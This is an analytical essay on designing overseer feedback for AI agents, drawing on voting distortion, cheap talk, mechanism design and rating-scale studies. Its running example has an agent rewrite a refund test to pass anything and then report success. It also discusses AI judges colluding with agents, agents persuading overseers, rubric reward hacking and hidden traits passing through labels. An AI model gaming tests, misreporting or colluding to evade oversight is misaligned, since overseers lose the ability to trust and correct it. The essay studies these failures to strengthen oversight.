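Cutting the remaining variance to a quarter takes twice as many words when feedback covers one quality, and about a thousand times as many when it covers ten. Nobody could learn a list of a million labels, but overseers can manage a vocabulary of that size by combining a few short answers. A rubric with ten four-point scales, for example, has 1,048,576 possible messages.

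The assumption that the ten qualities are equal and unrelated is unfavorable to a small menu. In real sessions, some qualities matter much more than others, and an agent that does well on one probably tends to do well on several. If so, a few words capture more of the information. The loss also depends on what the developer wants to know. If only the total of the ten qualities matters, the overseer can add them up and report a single number. Four well-chosen grades then leave only about 12% of the variance in the total unexplained. That is enough to choose between two fixes, but not to repair the agent.

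A small menu loses more information when qualities interact. Blumrosen and colleagues contrast their result with combinatorial auctions, which sell several goods at once and let bidders value any bundle of them. In those auctions, finding the best or even a nearly best allocation can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods. A left shoe may be worthless without the right one, so a bidder can have a separate value for every bundle. Ten goods make 1,023 possible bundles, and thirty make more than a billion. If a bundle's value were always the sum of the values of its goods, a bidder could describe the values of all 1,023 bundles with ten numbers.

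Faults in an agent's work can interact. Rewriting a refund test may be acceptable if the agent explains that the old test was wrong, and reporting success is acceptable if the tests are sound. But rewriting the test to accept any result and then reporting success is deceptive. A rubric that adds up separate marks for "changed a test" and "reported success" can't capture this unless it also has a criterion for the combination. An overseer writing in ordinary language can describe the combination in one sentence.

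### When raters want different things

In the cases so far, everyone agrees on what counts as good, and the only problem is getting each person's knowledge to the developer. But raters often want different things from a chatbot, and a menu then also loses information about how much each of them cares.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, adapted here to 100 raters. Fifty slightly prefer answer A to answer B and would get a benefit of about 0.5 from either. The other fifty would get 1 from B and nothing from A. The preference labels split 50–50, so a developer who sees only the labels could just as reasonably pick A as B. Picking A gives a total benefit of about 25, while B would have given about 75.

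Here, the total benefit of the best option is 3 times that of the option the voting rule picks. The largest value this ratio can take is called the rule's distortion. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. If the distortion is 3, the rule achieves a third of the possible benefit in the worst case.

Even complete rankings can give high distortion. Suppose raters rank m options, and each rater's benefits add up to 1 so that everyone has equal weight. If the option with the most first places wins, at least 1/m of the raters must have ranked it first. Each of them gets at least 1/m from it, since it is their favourite of m options. The winner's average benefit is therefore at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that doesn't use chance improves on this by more than a constant factor.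 A rule that picks the winner by a suitably weighted lottery can do much better. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives the first such rule whose distortion grows only as √m, the slowest growth possible with rankings.

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, asked how many bits each voter must send if the designer can choose any question instead of asking for a ranking. With m options, guaranteeing a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per voter if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if the designer draws the question at random and puts the same one to everybody. For 1,000 options and a target distortion of 5, that is on the order of 200 bits per voter with a fixed question and 8 with a random one, although these formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The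 saving comes from randomness in the question, although some later summaries attribute it to randomness in how the rule picks a winner.

Collecting more bits of feedback does not always help. A voter's full ranking of m options takes roughly m log m bits, and the best distortion it allows still grows with m. Asking voters roughly how much they would benefit from their favourite options takes fewer bits and can keep the distortion below a constant. A menu's designer should therefore consider what the options measure before adding more of them. Letting overseers choose between "slightly better" and "much better" may be more useful than giving them a third answer to compare.

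Asking different voters different questions helps even more. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier work in which each voter named only one option, which takes log₂ m bits, and the distortion still stayed below a constant. They studied common questions because elections normally use the same ballot for everyone. A developer has more freedom and could ask some raters to approve only excellent answers and others to approve anything usable, much as the auction sets different cut-offs for Alice and Bob. It would have to record which instructions each rater received, or the approvals would be impossible to interpret.

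The results are less pessimistic if preferences behave like distances, so that people with similar views like similar options. Rankings are then enough to achieve a distortion of 3, however many options there are. But *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a rule without randomness needs at least n/2 bits in total from n voters to guarantee that distortion, no matter how many rounds of questions it uses.

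### What preference labels cannot reveal

A distortion that grows with the number of options would be hopeless for a language model, which can answer a prompt in practically unlimited ways. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the number of options stops mattering if raters' choices are partly random. In their model, each user i gets a benefit u_i(x) between 0 and 1 from answer x, and compares answers according to

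P(user i prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_i(x) − u_i(y))).

This is the formula that developers use to fit a reward model, except that each user has their own benefits instead of sharing one set of scores. The number β measures how reliably choices follow benefits. At β = 5, a user who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If the benefits differ by only 0.2, the user picks the better one 73% of the time.

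Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method of turning the labels into a model can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. More labels from more users would not help, because the result already holds with an unlimited supply.

Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. With β = 5, take 1,000 users and a large number of possible answers, one of which contains a medical warning. For 112 users the warning is vital: they get 1 from that answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 888 get 0 from it and 0.05 from each of the others. Compare the warning with any other answer. The minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 43.8% of the time, which comes to

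0.112 × 0.993 + 0.888 × 0.438 = 0.50.

Every other pair of answers also splits 50–50, because nobody prefers either one. The labels are therefore indistinguishable from coin tosses and can't be used to identify the warning, even though its average benefit is 0.112, about 2.5 times the 0.044 of any other answer.

The formula loses part of the strength of the minority's preference. Someone in the minority cares 20 times as much as someone in the majority, but moves the chance of a win away from 50% by only about 8 times as much, since no one can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. This gives the same loss of 2.5 (20 divided by 8). It is also why inconsistent raters can be more informative than decisive ones. When β is small, a rater with a weak preference often picks the worse answer, and how often this happens shows how weak the preference is. A rater who always picks the better answer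 gives the same label however large the difference is.

Ordinary preference training can lose more than this unavoidable amount. Gölz and colleagues show that without the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the training's distortion at β = 5 is above 2.5 and at most 6.4. For large β, it is at least about β, roughly double the unavoidable loss. With the penalty, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer chooses the comparison pairs badly enough. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on the labels without a separate reward model.

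The exponential loss comes from a hypothetical case with three answers. Most users like C best and get a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores A and B mainly by how often each beats C. The minority's choices can give B slightly more wins than A, and therefore a higher score. If the original model almost never writes C and the penalty keeps it that way, training mainly shifts the model between A and B, and it favors B even though hardly anybody wants it.

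An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this extra loss. It treats training as a game between two models, in which each is rewarded for producing answers that users would prefer to the other's. The trained model's answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model that the penalty allows. Since one of those rivals is the model with the greatest average benefit, the trained model's average benefit can't be too far below the maximum. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.5 at β = 5, with or without the penalty. Much of the possible damage from preference labels therefore comes from compressing them into one score per answer, and a developer can avoid that step without altering the overseer's menu.

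All these figures are worst cases, from populations that Gölz and colleagues built to make the loss as large as possible. They did not measure how closely real users resemble these populations. When users mostly agree, as they presumably do about whether code runs, preference labels may lose very little information. The results are most worrying when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else and the developer has no other way to learn this.

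Slightly richer feedback can recover a lot of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each type is. In another model, picking the best of three answers reveals almost everything about raters' preferences. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is. These results rest on assumptions about how preferences are structured, but a developer can, with little effort, record which labels came from the same rater and how long each one took, without adding any options to the menu.

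### Does every fixed list of criteria fail somewhere?

Chen and colleagues raise a broader objection to fixed rubrics in their survey of the field. They cite a theorem that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true objective with which it has zero correlation. They conclude that as tasks become more varied, a fixed rubric's chance of staying aligned with the true objective approaches zero, however carefully it is designed.

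The theorem comes from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to justify having a language model write new criteria for each prompt. It assumes a finite list of criteria, each of which gives every answer a number, and a score that is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The "true reward", meaning what the developer wants, can be any function of the prompt and answer with finite, non-zero variance. The theorem states that for every such list, there is a true reward that no choice of weights can predict better than a constant guess.

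For example, suppose a rubric for coding agents has two criteria: whether the agent changed a test, and whether its report mentions changing one. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common, and that the developer wants the report to be accurate.

| Changed a test | Report mentions a change | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

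Half the agents that changed a test reported accurately, and so did half of those that didn't. Whether the report mentions a change doesn't predict accuracy by itself either. No weighted sum of the two marks correlates with accuracy, so a developer who trained on this rubric would be rewarding something unrelated to honesty.

In the general proof, each criterion is a direction in a space of possible rewards. A list of n criteria, together with the constant, covers at most n + 1 directions. If there are more than n + 1 distinguishable kinds of answer, at least one direction is left over, and a reward along it is uncorrelated with every criterion. In the example, there are four kinds of session, and the two criteria and the constant cover three directions, which leaves accuracy as the fourth.

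But the developer can tell whether the report was accurate by reading the two marks in the example together. The failure comes from adding the marks up, and it disappears if the developer checks whether they match or adds a criterion for accurate reporting. The theorem covers only weighted sums, so it does not show that the completed rubric lacks the information the developer needs.

Gupta and colleagues' proof also shows only that a bad case exists. They pick the true reward after seeing the criteria, so that the criteria will miss it. A careful rubric author does the opposite, choosing criteria because they seem related to the goal. Gupta and colleagues do not estimate how likely a developer's actual goal is to be such a bad case, and their proof does not support the probability approaching zero that Chen and colleagues describe. They write that their theorems offer insight into how fixed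 criteria fail, and do not refute how such criteria perform in complex real settings.

The theorem doesn't favour their alternative either. They only conjecture informally that new criteria for each prompt would escape the problem. Once a developer chooses a model to write and apply those criteria, the procedure assigns one score to each prompt and answer. That score can be treated as a list with a single criterion, so the same proof gives a true reward that is uncorrelated with it. The same is true of a judge that converts free-text comments into a number. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer free text to a menu if both end up as a fixed score.

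*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical reason to expect gaps in a list of criteria. An author can list the facts and disclaimers that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead. In the rubrics the paper analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of a defect. Models can exploit this imbalance during training by adding whatever earns marks. For instance, an agent that rewrites the refund test could still earn every mark for a clear explanation, tidy code and a full set of passing tests.

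## Does a small menu prevent slanted reports and manipulation of the overseer?

The calculations so far assume that overseers report what they believe, but some have reasons not to. A vendor may want its batches to look tidy, a team may be reviewing an agent that it built, and an AI judge may favor answers that resemble its own. Even an honest overseer can reach the wrong verdict after reading something persuasive that the agent wrote.

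### Slant limits how many words carry meaning

Economists study slanted reports with models of cheap talk, meaning communication that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the original model. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and chooses a message. The receiver then responds with an action that affects both of them.

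Let the overseer be the sender and the developer the receiver. The quality q of a session is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the overseer sees it. The developer gives the session a score a and wants it to equal q. The overseer wants the score to be higher than q by an amount b, the slant. Their losses are

developer: (a − q)²,  overseer: (a − q − b)².

The overseer and the developer both know b. Suppose it is 0.1 and the developer takes exact scores at face value. An overseer who sees a quality of 0.5 will then report 0.6. When the developer catches on and subtracts 0.1, the overseer has to report 0.7 to get the same result, and so on. This escalation makes exact reports unreliable, but coarse reports can stay reliable. If the only words are "poor" and "good", the overseer can't exaggerate slightly, because switching words moves the score a long way, often further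 than even a slanted overseer wants.

Crawford and Sobel prove that every stable arrangement has this form. The overseer divides the range of qualities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the session is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such arrangements exist and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

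To find how many intervals are possible, look at the boundary between two words, as Dean (2017) does in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Say that one word covers qualities from t₀ to t₁ and the next covers t₁ to t₂. The developer responds to each word with the midpoint of its interval. An overseer who sees exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the two words, so the score this overseer wants, t₁ + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranging gives

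t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each word therefore covers an interval 4b wider than the word below it. If the lowest of N intervals has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N words can carry meaning only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.1, two words satisfy this condition (0.4) and three do not (1.2). "Poor" then covers qualities below 0.3 and "good" covers the rest, so the developer scores "poor" as 0.15 and "good" as 0.65. An overseer who sees a quality of 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both scores.

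The table gives the limit for several slants. The last two columns show how much of the variance in quality remains after the report, first with the slanted overseer and then with an honest one who has the same number of words.

| Slant b | Most words that carry meaning | Variance left, slanted overseer | Variance left, honest overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% | 25% |
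| 0.05 | 3 | 19% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At a slant of 0.1, a developer loses nothing by replacing a five-point scale, or a page of prose about quality, with two buttons, because the overseer can credibly report only two levels of quality. On a longer scale, the extra grades would become synonyms, with 3, 4 and 5 all meaning "good". The wording makes no difference either, and Dean remarks that the players could use the names of football teams.

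But the slant remains with two buttons, because the overseer still presses "good" for anything above 0.3 and the developer still learns less than an honest overseer would convey with the same buttons. A menu with fewer words than the limit does harm. With a slant of 0.01, cutting the menu from seven words to two raises the remaining variance from 4% to 25%. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, both parties would choose the arrangement with the most words if asked before the overseer has seen the session. A developer who doesn't know the slant should therefore err towards a longer menu, since in this model unused words do little harm and missing ones can do a lot. No menu guarantees that the words will carry meaning, because it is also always stable for the overseer to press buttons at random and the developer to ignore them.

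The model leaves out evidence, which matters a great deal in oversight. If an overseer writes "it rewrote the refund test so that any result passes" and quotes the changed line, the developer can check the claim in a minute. Such a claim is not cheap talk, so the model's limit on the number of words does not apply to it. Where interests diverge, a menu may be as good as free text for opinions about quality, but it is worse for findings that the overseer could prove.

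The limit also assumes a single message that always arrives intact. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that random errors can make reports more informative. With a slant of 0.3, an overseer with two buttons would always press "good". Suppose the system randomly changes 30% of "good" messages to "poor". A developer who receives "poor" knows that it may be an error, and lowers the score only to 0.38. This reduction is small enough that an overseer who sees a quality below about 0.18 will sincerely press "poor". After "good", the developer gives a score of 0.59, and the average squared error falls by about 14%. Blume and colleagues also describe a result by Krishna and Morgan that a preliminary exchange followed by a final report nearly always does better than a single message. This second result is more practical, because developers are unlikely to corrupt their own records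 on purpose, and auditors would object if they did. It supports letting developers and overseers talk before the overseer settles on a label.

### Comparisons and votes are harder to slant

A preference label can be credible when a rating is not. Suppose an overseer with slant b reads two fixes, A and B, whose qualities are unrelated, and would like both scores to be too high by b. The overseer may say only which fix is better. On hearing "A is better", the developer gives A a score of 2/3 and B a score of 1/3, which are the average qualities of the better and the worse of two random fixes. A lie would swap the two scores and change the overseer's total loss by

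2/3 × (quality of A − quality of B).

The slant has cancelled out, so if A is better, the change is positive and the overseer is worse off for lying, however large b is. Economists call this comparative cheap talk. Praising one fix means criticising the other, so an overseer who wants to inflate everything gains nothing from a false comparison. Even at a slant of 0.3, where a rating of either fix would give the developer no information, a truthful preference label removes a third of the variance in the two qualities.

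This is probably the best theoretical argument for preference labels, but it has two limits. It holds only if the overseer has the same slant towards both fixes. If B came from the overseer's own team and the overseer wants to favour it by an extra 0.2, a developer who takes labels at face value will wrongly conclude that B is better whenever A is better by less than 0.2. A comparison also doesn't show how good either session was in absolute terms, so if agents falsified the tests in both, the overseer will still label one as better.

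Raters can also slant their reports even if they have no bias towards high or low scores. In *Communication for Public Goods*, Kawamura (2008) studies a decision maker who asks many people what they want, then sets the level of something they all share to the average of what they seem to want. Suppose five raters report how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them wants 0.6. If the other four average 0.5, an honest report leads to a level of 0.52, but a report of 1 leads to exactly 0.6. Raters on either side of the middle have a reason to exaggerate further in their own direction, and this incentive grows with the number of raters because each has less influence.

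Kawamura shows that yes-or-no messages remain credible however many people take part. If the question is whether the chatbot should be more cautious than 0.5, a rater who wants 0.6 says yes and cannot give a stronger answer. Finer messages can also convey some information, but in certain settings the most informative arrangement approaches a plain yes or no as the group grows. Large groups lose little information because individual errors average out. With 100 honest yes-or-no answers, the developer's estimate of the average wish would typically be off by 0.014. In this setting, a small menu prevents a kind of distortion that a scale or a comment box would encourage.

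It works because raters are stating their own wishes and don't know each other's. Five overseers who all saw the same agent rewrite the same test have no such reason to exaggerate, unless they disagree about what should happen to the agent. Kawamura treats personal bias as a separate source of distortion. If a vendor's raters all want high scores, they will say yes too often, and averaging their answers won't remove the shared bias.

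### A restriction can remove bad outcomes

Spectrum auctions gave economists a more pressing reason to shorten messages. One US auction, described in the lecture *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* (Milgrom, 2009), offered 1,132 radio licences. Naming a price for every combination would require 2^1,132 numbers from each bidder, a quantity with 341 digits. Designers therefore have to restrict the bids. But a restriction can make a bad outcome stable by removing the message that someone would have used to upset it.

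*Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions* (Milgrom, 2010) gives a condition that rules this out, called the outcome closure property. It holds if, when everyone else keeps to the short list of messages, a participant can use some message on that list to get, at least approximately, any result they could get with the full language.

If outcome closure holds, restricting people to the short list creates no new stable outcomes. In any stable outcome under the restriction, each person has chosen the best message on the short list, given what the others are doing. If one of them could do better with a message from the full language, then by outcome closure some message on the short list would bring the same improvement, which contradicts their having already chosen the best one. A theorem by Eduardo Perez, which Milgrom cites, shows the converse, that if outcome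 closure fails, the restriction creates a new stable outcome for some preferences.

Restrictions can also remove stable outcomes, including bad ones. Milgrom's example is the sale of advertising positions beside search results, where each winner pays the highest losing bid. Suppose bidder 1 values the top position at 10 and the second at 6, while bidder 2 values them at 8 and 5. If they can bid separately for each position, bidder 1 can bid 10 for the top one only and bidder 2 can bid 5 for the second one only. Neither faces any competition, so both pay nothing. Neither wants to change, since bidder 2 would have to pay 10 for a top position worth 8. If each bidder can instead make only one bid, which counts for both positions, bidder 2 can't compete for the second position without also competing for the first. Bidder 2's bid then sets a price for bidder 1, which eliminates the outcome in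 which the seller earns nothing.

Two reviewers who want to avoid friction could do something similar. If each can choose what to comment on, one may discuss only the agent's code and the other only its report, so they never contradict each other. A form that requires both to give a verdict on the whole session makes this harder.

For overseer feedback, outcome closure means that the menu has a message for every response that a free-text comment could have brought about. Suppose the developer might accept a session, use it as a negative example in training, or open an investigation. If the menu has only "approve" and "reject", an overseer who suspects concealed tampering cannot start an investigation and settles for "reject". That outcome is stable only because the menu has no "investigate" button. Adding one would fix the problem, provided that the developer has thought of every response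 that might become necessary.

*Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) shows that a restriction that adds no stable outcomes can still eliminate the good ones. In some of its examples, the restriction eliminates every outcome that is stable regardless of the participants' private information. The one-bid rule prevents zero revenue, but the seller's income can still be arbitrarily small compared with the income under a standard auction in which bidders have no reason to misstate their values. Dütting and colleagues design another simplified auction that keeps the efficient outcome and always recovers at least half of the standard payments for every position except the first.

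Their main objection is that Milgrom's result, that a simplified auction keeps a good outcome while losing the bad one, requires bidders to know how much the others value each position. With that knowledge, they can choose the single short message that leads to the right result. Dütting and colleagues show that when several goods are auctioned at once, bidders who know each other's values can reach an efficient outcome with a number of bids that grows only as the square of the number of bidders, while bidders who don't know them may need to bid on every possible bundle.

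Most overseers resemble the second group. A rater usually doesn't know what the other raters saw, how they judged it or what the developer will do with the answers. That makes it hard to pick the button that will have the right effect, so the favourable half of Milgrom's result is less likely to carry over than the unfavourable half. The same ignorance also makes it harder for raters to conspire, which weakens the case for using a menu to stop them.

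### Menus and collusion in experiments

In theory, one bit from each person can be enough to coordinate a group. Dean gives the example of villagers who each decide whether to go hunting. Each gains 1 if they all go, and nobody gains anything otherwise. Each villager's cost of hunting is known only to them and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and slightly more than 1. Without communication, the only stable outcome is that nobody hunts, since each villager doubts that all the others will turn up. If each first announces "yes" or "no", they can all hunt whenever everyone says yes. With five villagers and costs of up to 1.1, this happens 62% of the time.

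The same one-bit announcement could in principle help AI agents cover for one another, or help an AI judge collude with the agent it oversees. Experiments on human collusion suggest that small menus make this harder in practice. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had people play a game in which cooperation could last only if the players shared an understanding that they would punish cheating. Some players could talk before the game, while others could send only messages from a limited set. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages for sustaining collusion, and promises to collude also helped.

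In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Kühn and Cooper report that even a minimal set of messages increased collusion at first. But the players could not use these messages to say what they would do if the other side cheated, and collusion soon collapsed. With an open chat window, collusion also declined at first but then recovered.

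The published version also tested a limited set of messages that let players threaten punishment, and credible threats still did not occur. This suggests that the collapse did not happen only because the menu lacked a threat. *Communication and Cooperation*, a methodological study by Cooper and Kühn, found that additional rounds of limited messages did not increase cooperation, and concludes that a limited set of messages is a poor substitute for chat. This is plausibly because people in a chat can give reasons, ask questions and check that the other person has understood the plan, none of which they can do with a list of ready-made sentences.

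This evidence supports a menu on channels where communication itself is the danger, such as messages between an agent and its AI judge, but it counts against one among overseers who need to work together. Two reviewers who suspect that an agent is tampering with tests have to agree on what to look for and what to do if they find it, and the free chat that helped players collude would help them too. However, the players were people in a laboratory game, and AI models that share training or have many rounds to practise might coordinate through a short list of messages much better than people do.

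### Limiting what the overseer reads

A menu for the overseer's reports does not stop the agent from persuading the overseer. The agent that rewrote the refund test could add two paragraphs arguing that the old test was out of date, and an overseer who believes them will press "approve". The menu does stop the overseer from passing that argument on in a report. A misled overseer with only two buttons can still pass on a wrong verdict, but one who writes freely may also repeat the agent's argument to the next reviewer, who may believe it too.

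Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed limiting what the overseer reads rather than what it says. His method, security amplification, is meant to combine many overseers into a group that is harder to manipulate than any one of them. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a threat or a clever argument for sabotage. Adding more overseers doesn't help by itself, because ten copies of one AI judge that read the same argument will all react the same way. The group has to divide the material so that no member sees enough of it to be at risk.

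For the refund test, the procedure could go like this:

1. An overseer receives a short question, "Did the agent tamper with the tests?", along with the code changes and the agent's report as sealed attachments. It can refer to the attachments and forward them, but it can't open them.
2. It splits the question into narrower ones, such as "Which lines of the test changed?", "Does the new line still compare the refund with the correct amount?" and "Does the report mention the change?" It sends each one, with the attachment it concerns, to another copy of itself.
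3. The copies continue splitting questions and attachments until every piece belongs to a fixed, finite set of permitted inputs. Only then does a copy read the piece and answer.
4. The answers must also come from the permitted set. They travel back up, and each copy combines the ones it receives.

An overseer of this kind is called a low-bandwidth overseer, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer can read as much of the original as time allows. With low-bandwidth oversight, no single person reads the agent's two persuasive paragraphs in full.

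The scheme works only if splitting a question produces simpler ones. Christiano measures complexity by imagining someone who makes up questions at random. If a question comes up with probability p, its complexity is log₂(1/p) bits. A narrow question tends to have a higher probability than the question it came from, because many different questions lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question splits into 16 parts, every part has to lose about five bits of information about the original. The process can then continue until the pieces are simpler than the simplest attack.

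Nobody knows how simple the simplest attack is. Christiano guessed that 10⁸ random questions would probably contain none and that 10³⁰ probably would contain some, and he was unsure where between them the danger begins. In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. Both are small compared with ordinary reading:

- Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸ possible phrases. Seven words make 10²⁸.
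- In random lowercase letters, the range runs from about 5 letters to about 20.
- In a picture with 16 shades of grey, it runs from about 6 pixels to about 24.

By one estimate, the range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, which is more predictable than random words. The free-text comment about the refund test in the first table has 13 words, so it would be near the safe end. A full session log would far exceed the upper end.

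The lower figure, 10⁸ permitted inputs, is small enough for people to test. Ten people who each invented a question every 30 seconds during normal working hours would produce about two million a year, so covering 10⁸ would take them 50 years. Christiano expects that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. An equally demanding test would then take five years at the low end of that range and less than three weeks at the high end. No such test is possible for 10³⁰. The smaller set would also be unusually easy to audit, because the developer could record the overseer's response to every input in one very large table, and an auditor could look up any entry.

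An overseer whom that table could replace also cannot use knowledge that people can apply only when they see the whole input. Someone may translate a French sentence well without being able to explain how, but a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence would have to work from a dictionary and a grammar book. Christiano accepts this loss. He thinks such a group could still reason its way to good answers and learn to use outside experts safely. He illustrates this with a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. They break their claims down from "a cat" to "pointed ears" and then to the angle between two lines, until a judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. After playing three rounds, he believed that an honest debater can win quite easily, but three rounds are very little evidence.

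A group can also split a question badly when every member is honest. Suppose the group divides the question of what an agent should do for a user into "What does the user value?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Both parts look harmless, but together they produce an agent that pursues a rough guess about the user's values as hard as it can, without checking back with the user. Somebody has to know in advance which ways of splitting a question are safe.

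Another alignment researcher, who was more hopeful about overseers that read freely, objected that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive. A developer that used one would probably end up with a less capable system than its rivals and would be under pressure to drop it. This researcher preferred to filter out strange inputs and let the overseer read the rest. Someone who had followed Christiano's work closely said he was undecided between the two kinds of overseer. The objection about competitiveness is a reasonable judgement, but nobody in this exchange had measured how much the restriction reduces capability. Checking a refund test in small pieces seems manageable, but it is much harder to judge, ten words at a time, whether a long report gives a misleading overall impression.

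A weaker version of the idea avoids most of these drawbacks. The developer can withhold the agent's explanations from the overseer, at least until the overseer has looked at the code changes and given a first verdict. The input is still far larger than 27 bits, and an agent could still put persuasive text in a code comment, but it loses its easiest way to persuade the overseer. The overseer can then read the explanation and give a second verdict, which can be compared with the first.

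### Small messages add up

In 2026, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues) and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi) found that a judge's hidden traits can, in some settings, reach the model in training through preference labels or scores alone. These findings cast doubt on an assumption behind the argument for short messages, that a message with few options can't do much harm.

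The number of bits helps explain why this is possible. Each further approve-or-reject verdict doubles the number of possible sequences, so 27 verdicts allow more sequences than Christiano's safe figure of 10⁸, and 100 verdicts allow more than 10³⁰. A set of 50,000 preference labels can carry up to 50,000 bits, enough to store about a thousand words of plain text. Most of that capacity is normally used for judgements of quality, and its size doesn't imply that a judge is using the rest on purpose. But limiting each label to two options does not rule out unwanted influence when one judge supplies all the labels.

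An auditor who checks such labels one at a time may find nothing wrong, because each choice between two similar answers can be defensible even when the choices as a whole lean in one direction. The same is true of a slanted human rater's labels. In both cases, the auditor can detect the lean only by comparing many labels with those of a judge or rater who doesn't share it.

A low-bandwidth overseer has some protection against this build-up if a fresh copy handles each piece of a task and the limit covers the question and all the answers that copy receives, combined. In training, however, every label changes the same model, so how much feedback one judge sends over the whole run matters more than the number of options on the menu.

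## Do fixed options make overseers agree, and does agreement mean they are right?

An auditor comparing two overseers' labels will usually start with raw agreement, the share of sessions to which both gave the same label. This figure can be very high even when the labels are unrelated to the quality of the sessions. Suppose two overseers read none of the sessions and independently mark a random 95% "fine" and the rest "faulty". Both say "fine" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of sessions and both say "faulty" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

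Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two overseers would agree if each chose labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The overseers who read nothing have a kappa of (0.905 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0. If they had agreed on 96% of sessions, their kappa would have been 0.58. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, used below, apply the same idea to larger groups of raters.

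In real data too, raw agreement can be high because raters give almost every item the same label. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), three AI judges answered "False" for nearly every item in one category. Their raw agreement was high, but kappa was low because they did not agree on which items deserved a "True". *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which two people and an AI judge marked every reply as not antisocial. Raw agreement was 100%, and the chance-corrected figure was undefined (zero divided by zero). These ratings don't show whether the three would recognise an antisocial reply.

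Two overseers can also have a high overall kappa without ever agreeing on when one of the labels applies. Suppose they apply the five fault labels to the 1,000 faulty sessions of the running example and agree on 940. Each overseer labels 30 sessions as concealed tampering, but the other labels those same 30 as wrong answers. Chance agreement is 0.356, so overall kappa is 0.91, but kappa for the tampering label alone is −0.03.

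If the developer now merges "tampering" into "wrong answer", raw agreement and kappa both rise to 1. The overseers see what they saw before but can no longer express their disagreement. Merging labels never reduces raw agreement, so a developer who uses raw agreement to choose a set of labels will tend to choose one that is too coarse.

### How many points should a rating scale have?

Psychologists have studied the length of rating scales since the 1920s. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales of different lengths, and 129 of them did so again one to three weeks later. The table shows how closely their two sets of ratings correlated, and how closely their ratings of details such as cleanliness correlated with an overall rating out of 100.

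| Options | Correlation with own later ratings | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The shortest scales were the least stable, which is evidence against the idea that fewer options make people more consistent. This is probably because a small change in a middling opinion can move a rating from one end of a two-point scale to the other, but only one step on a nine-point scale. The differences in Preston and Colman's measure of validity, shown in the last column, were not statistically significant. The measure is also a weak test of validity, because the overall rating came from the same person in the same questionnaire, so someone who was wrong about the restaurant could still score well.

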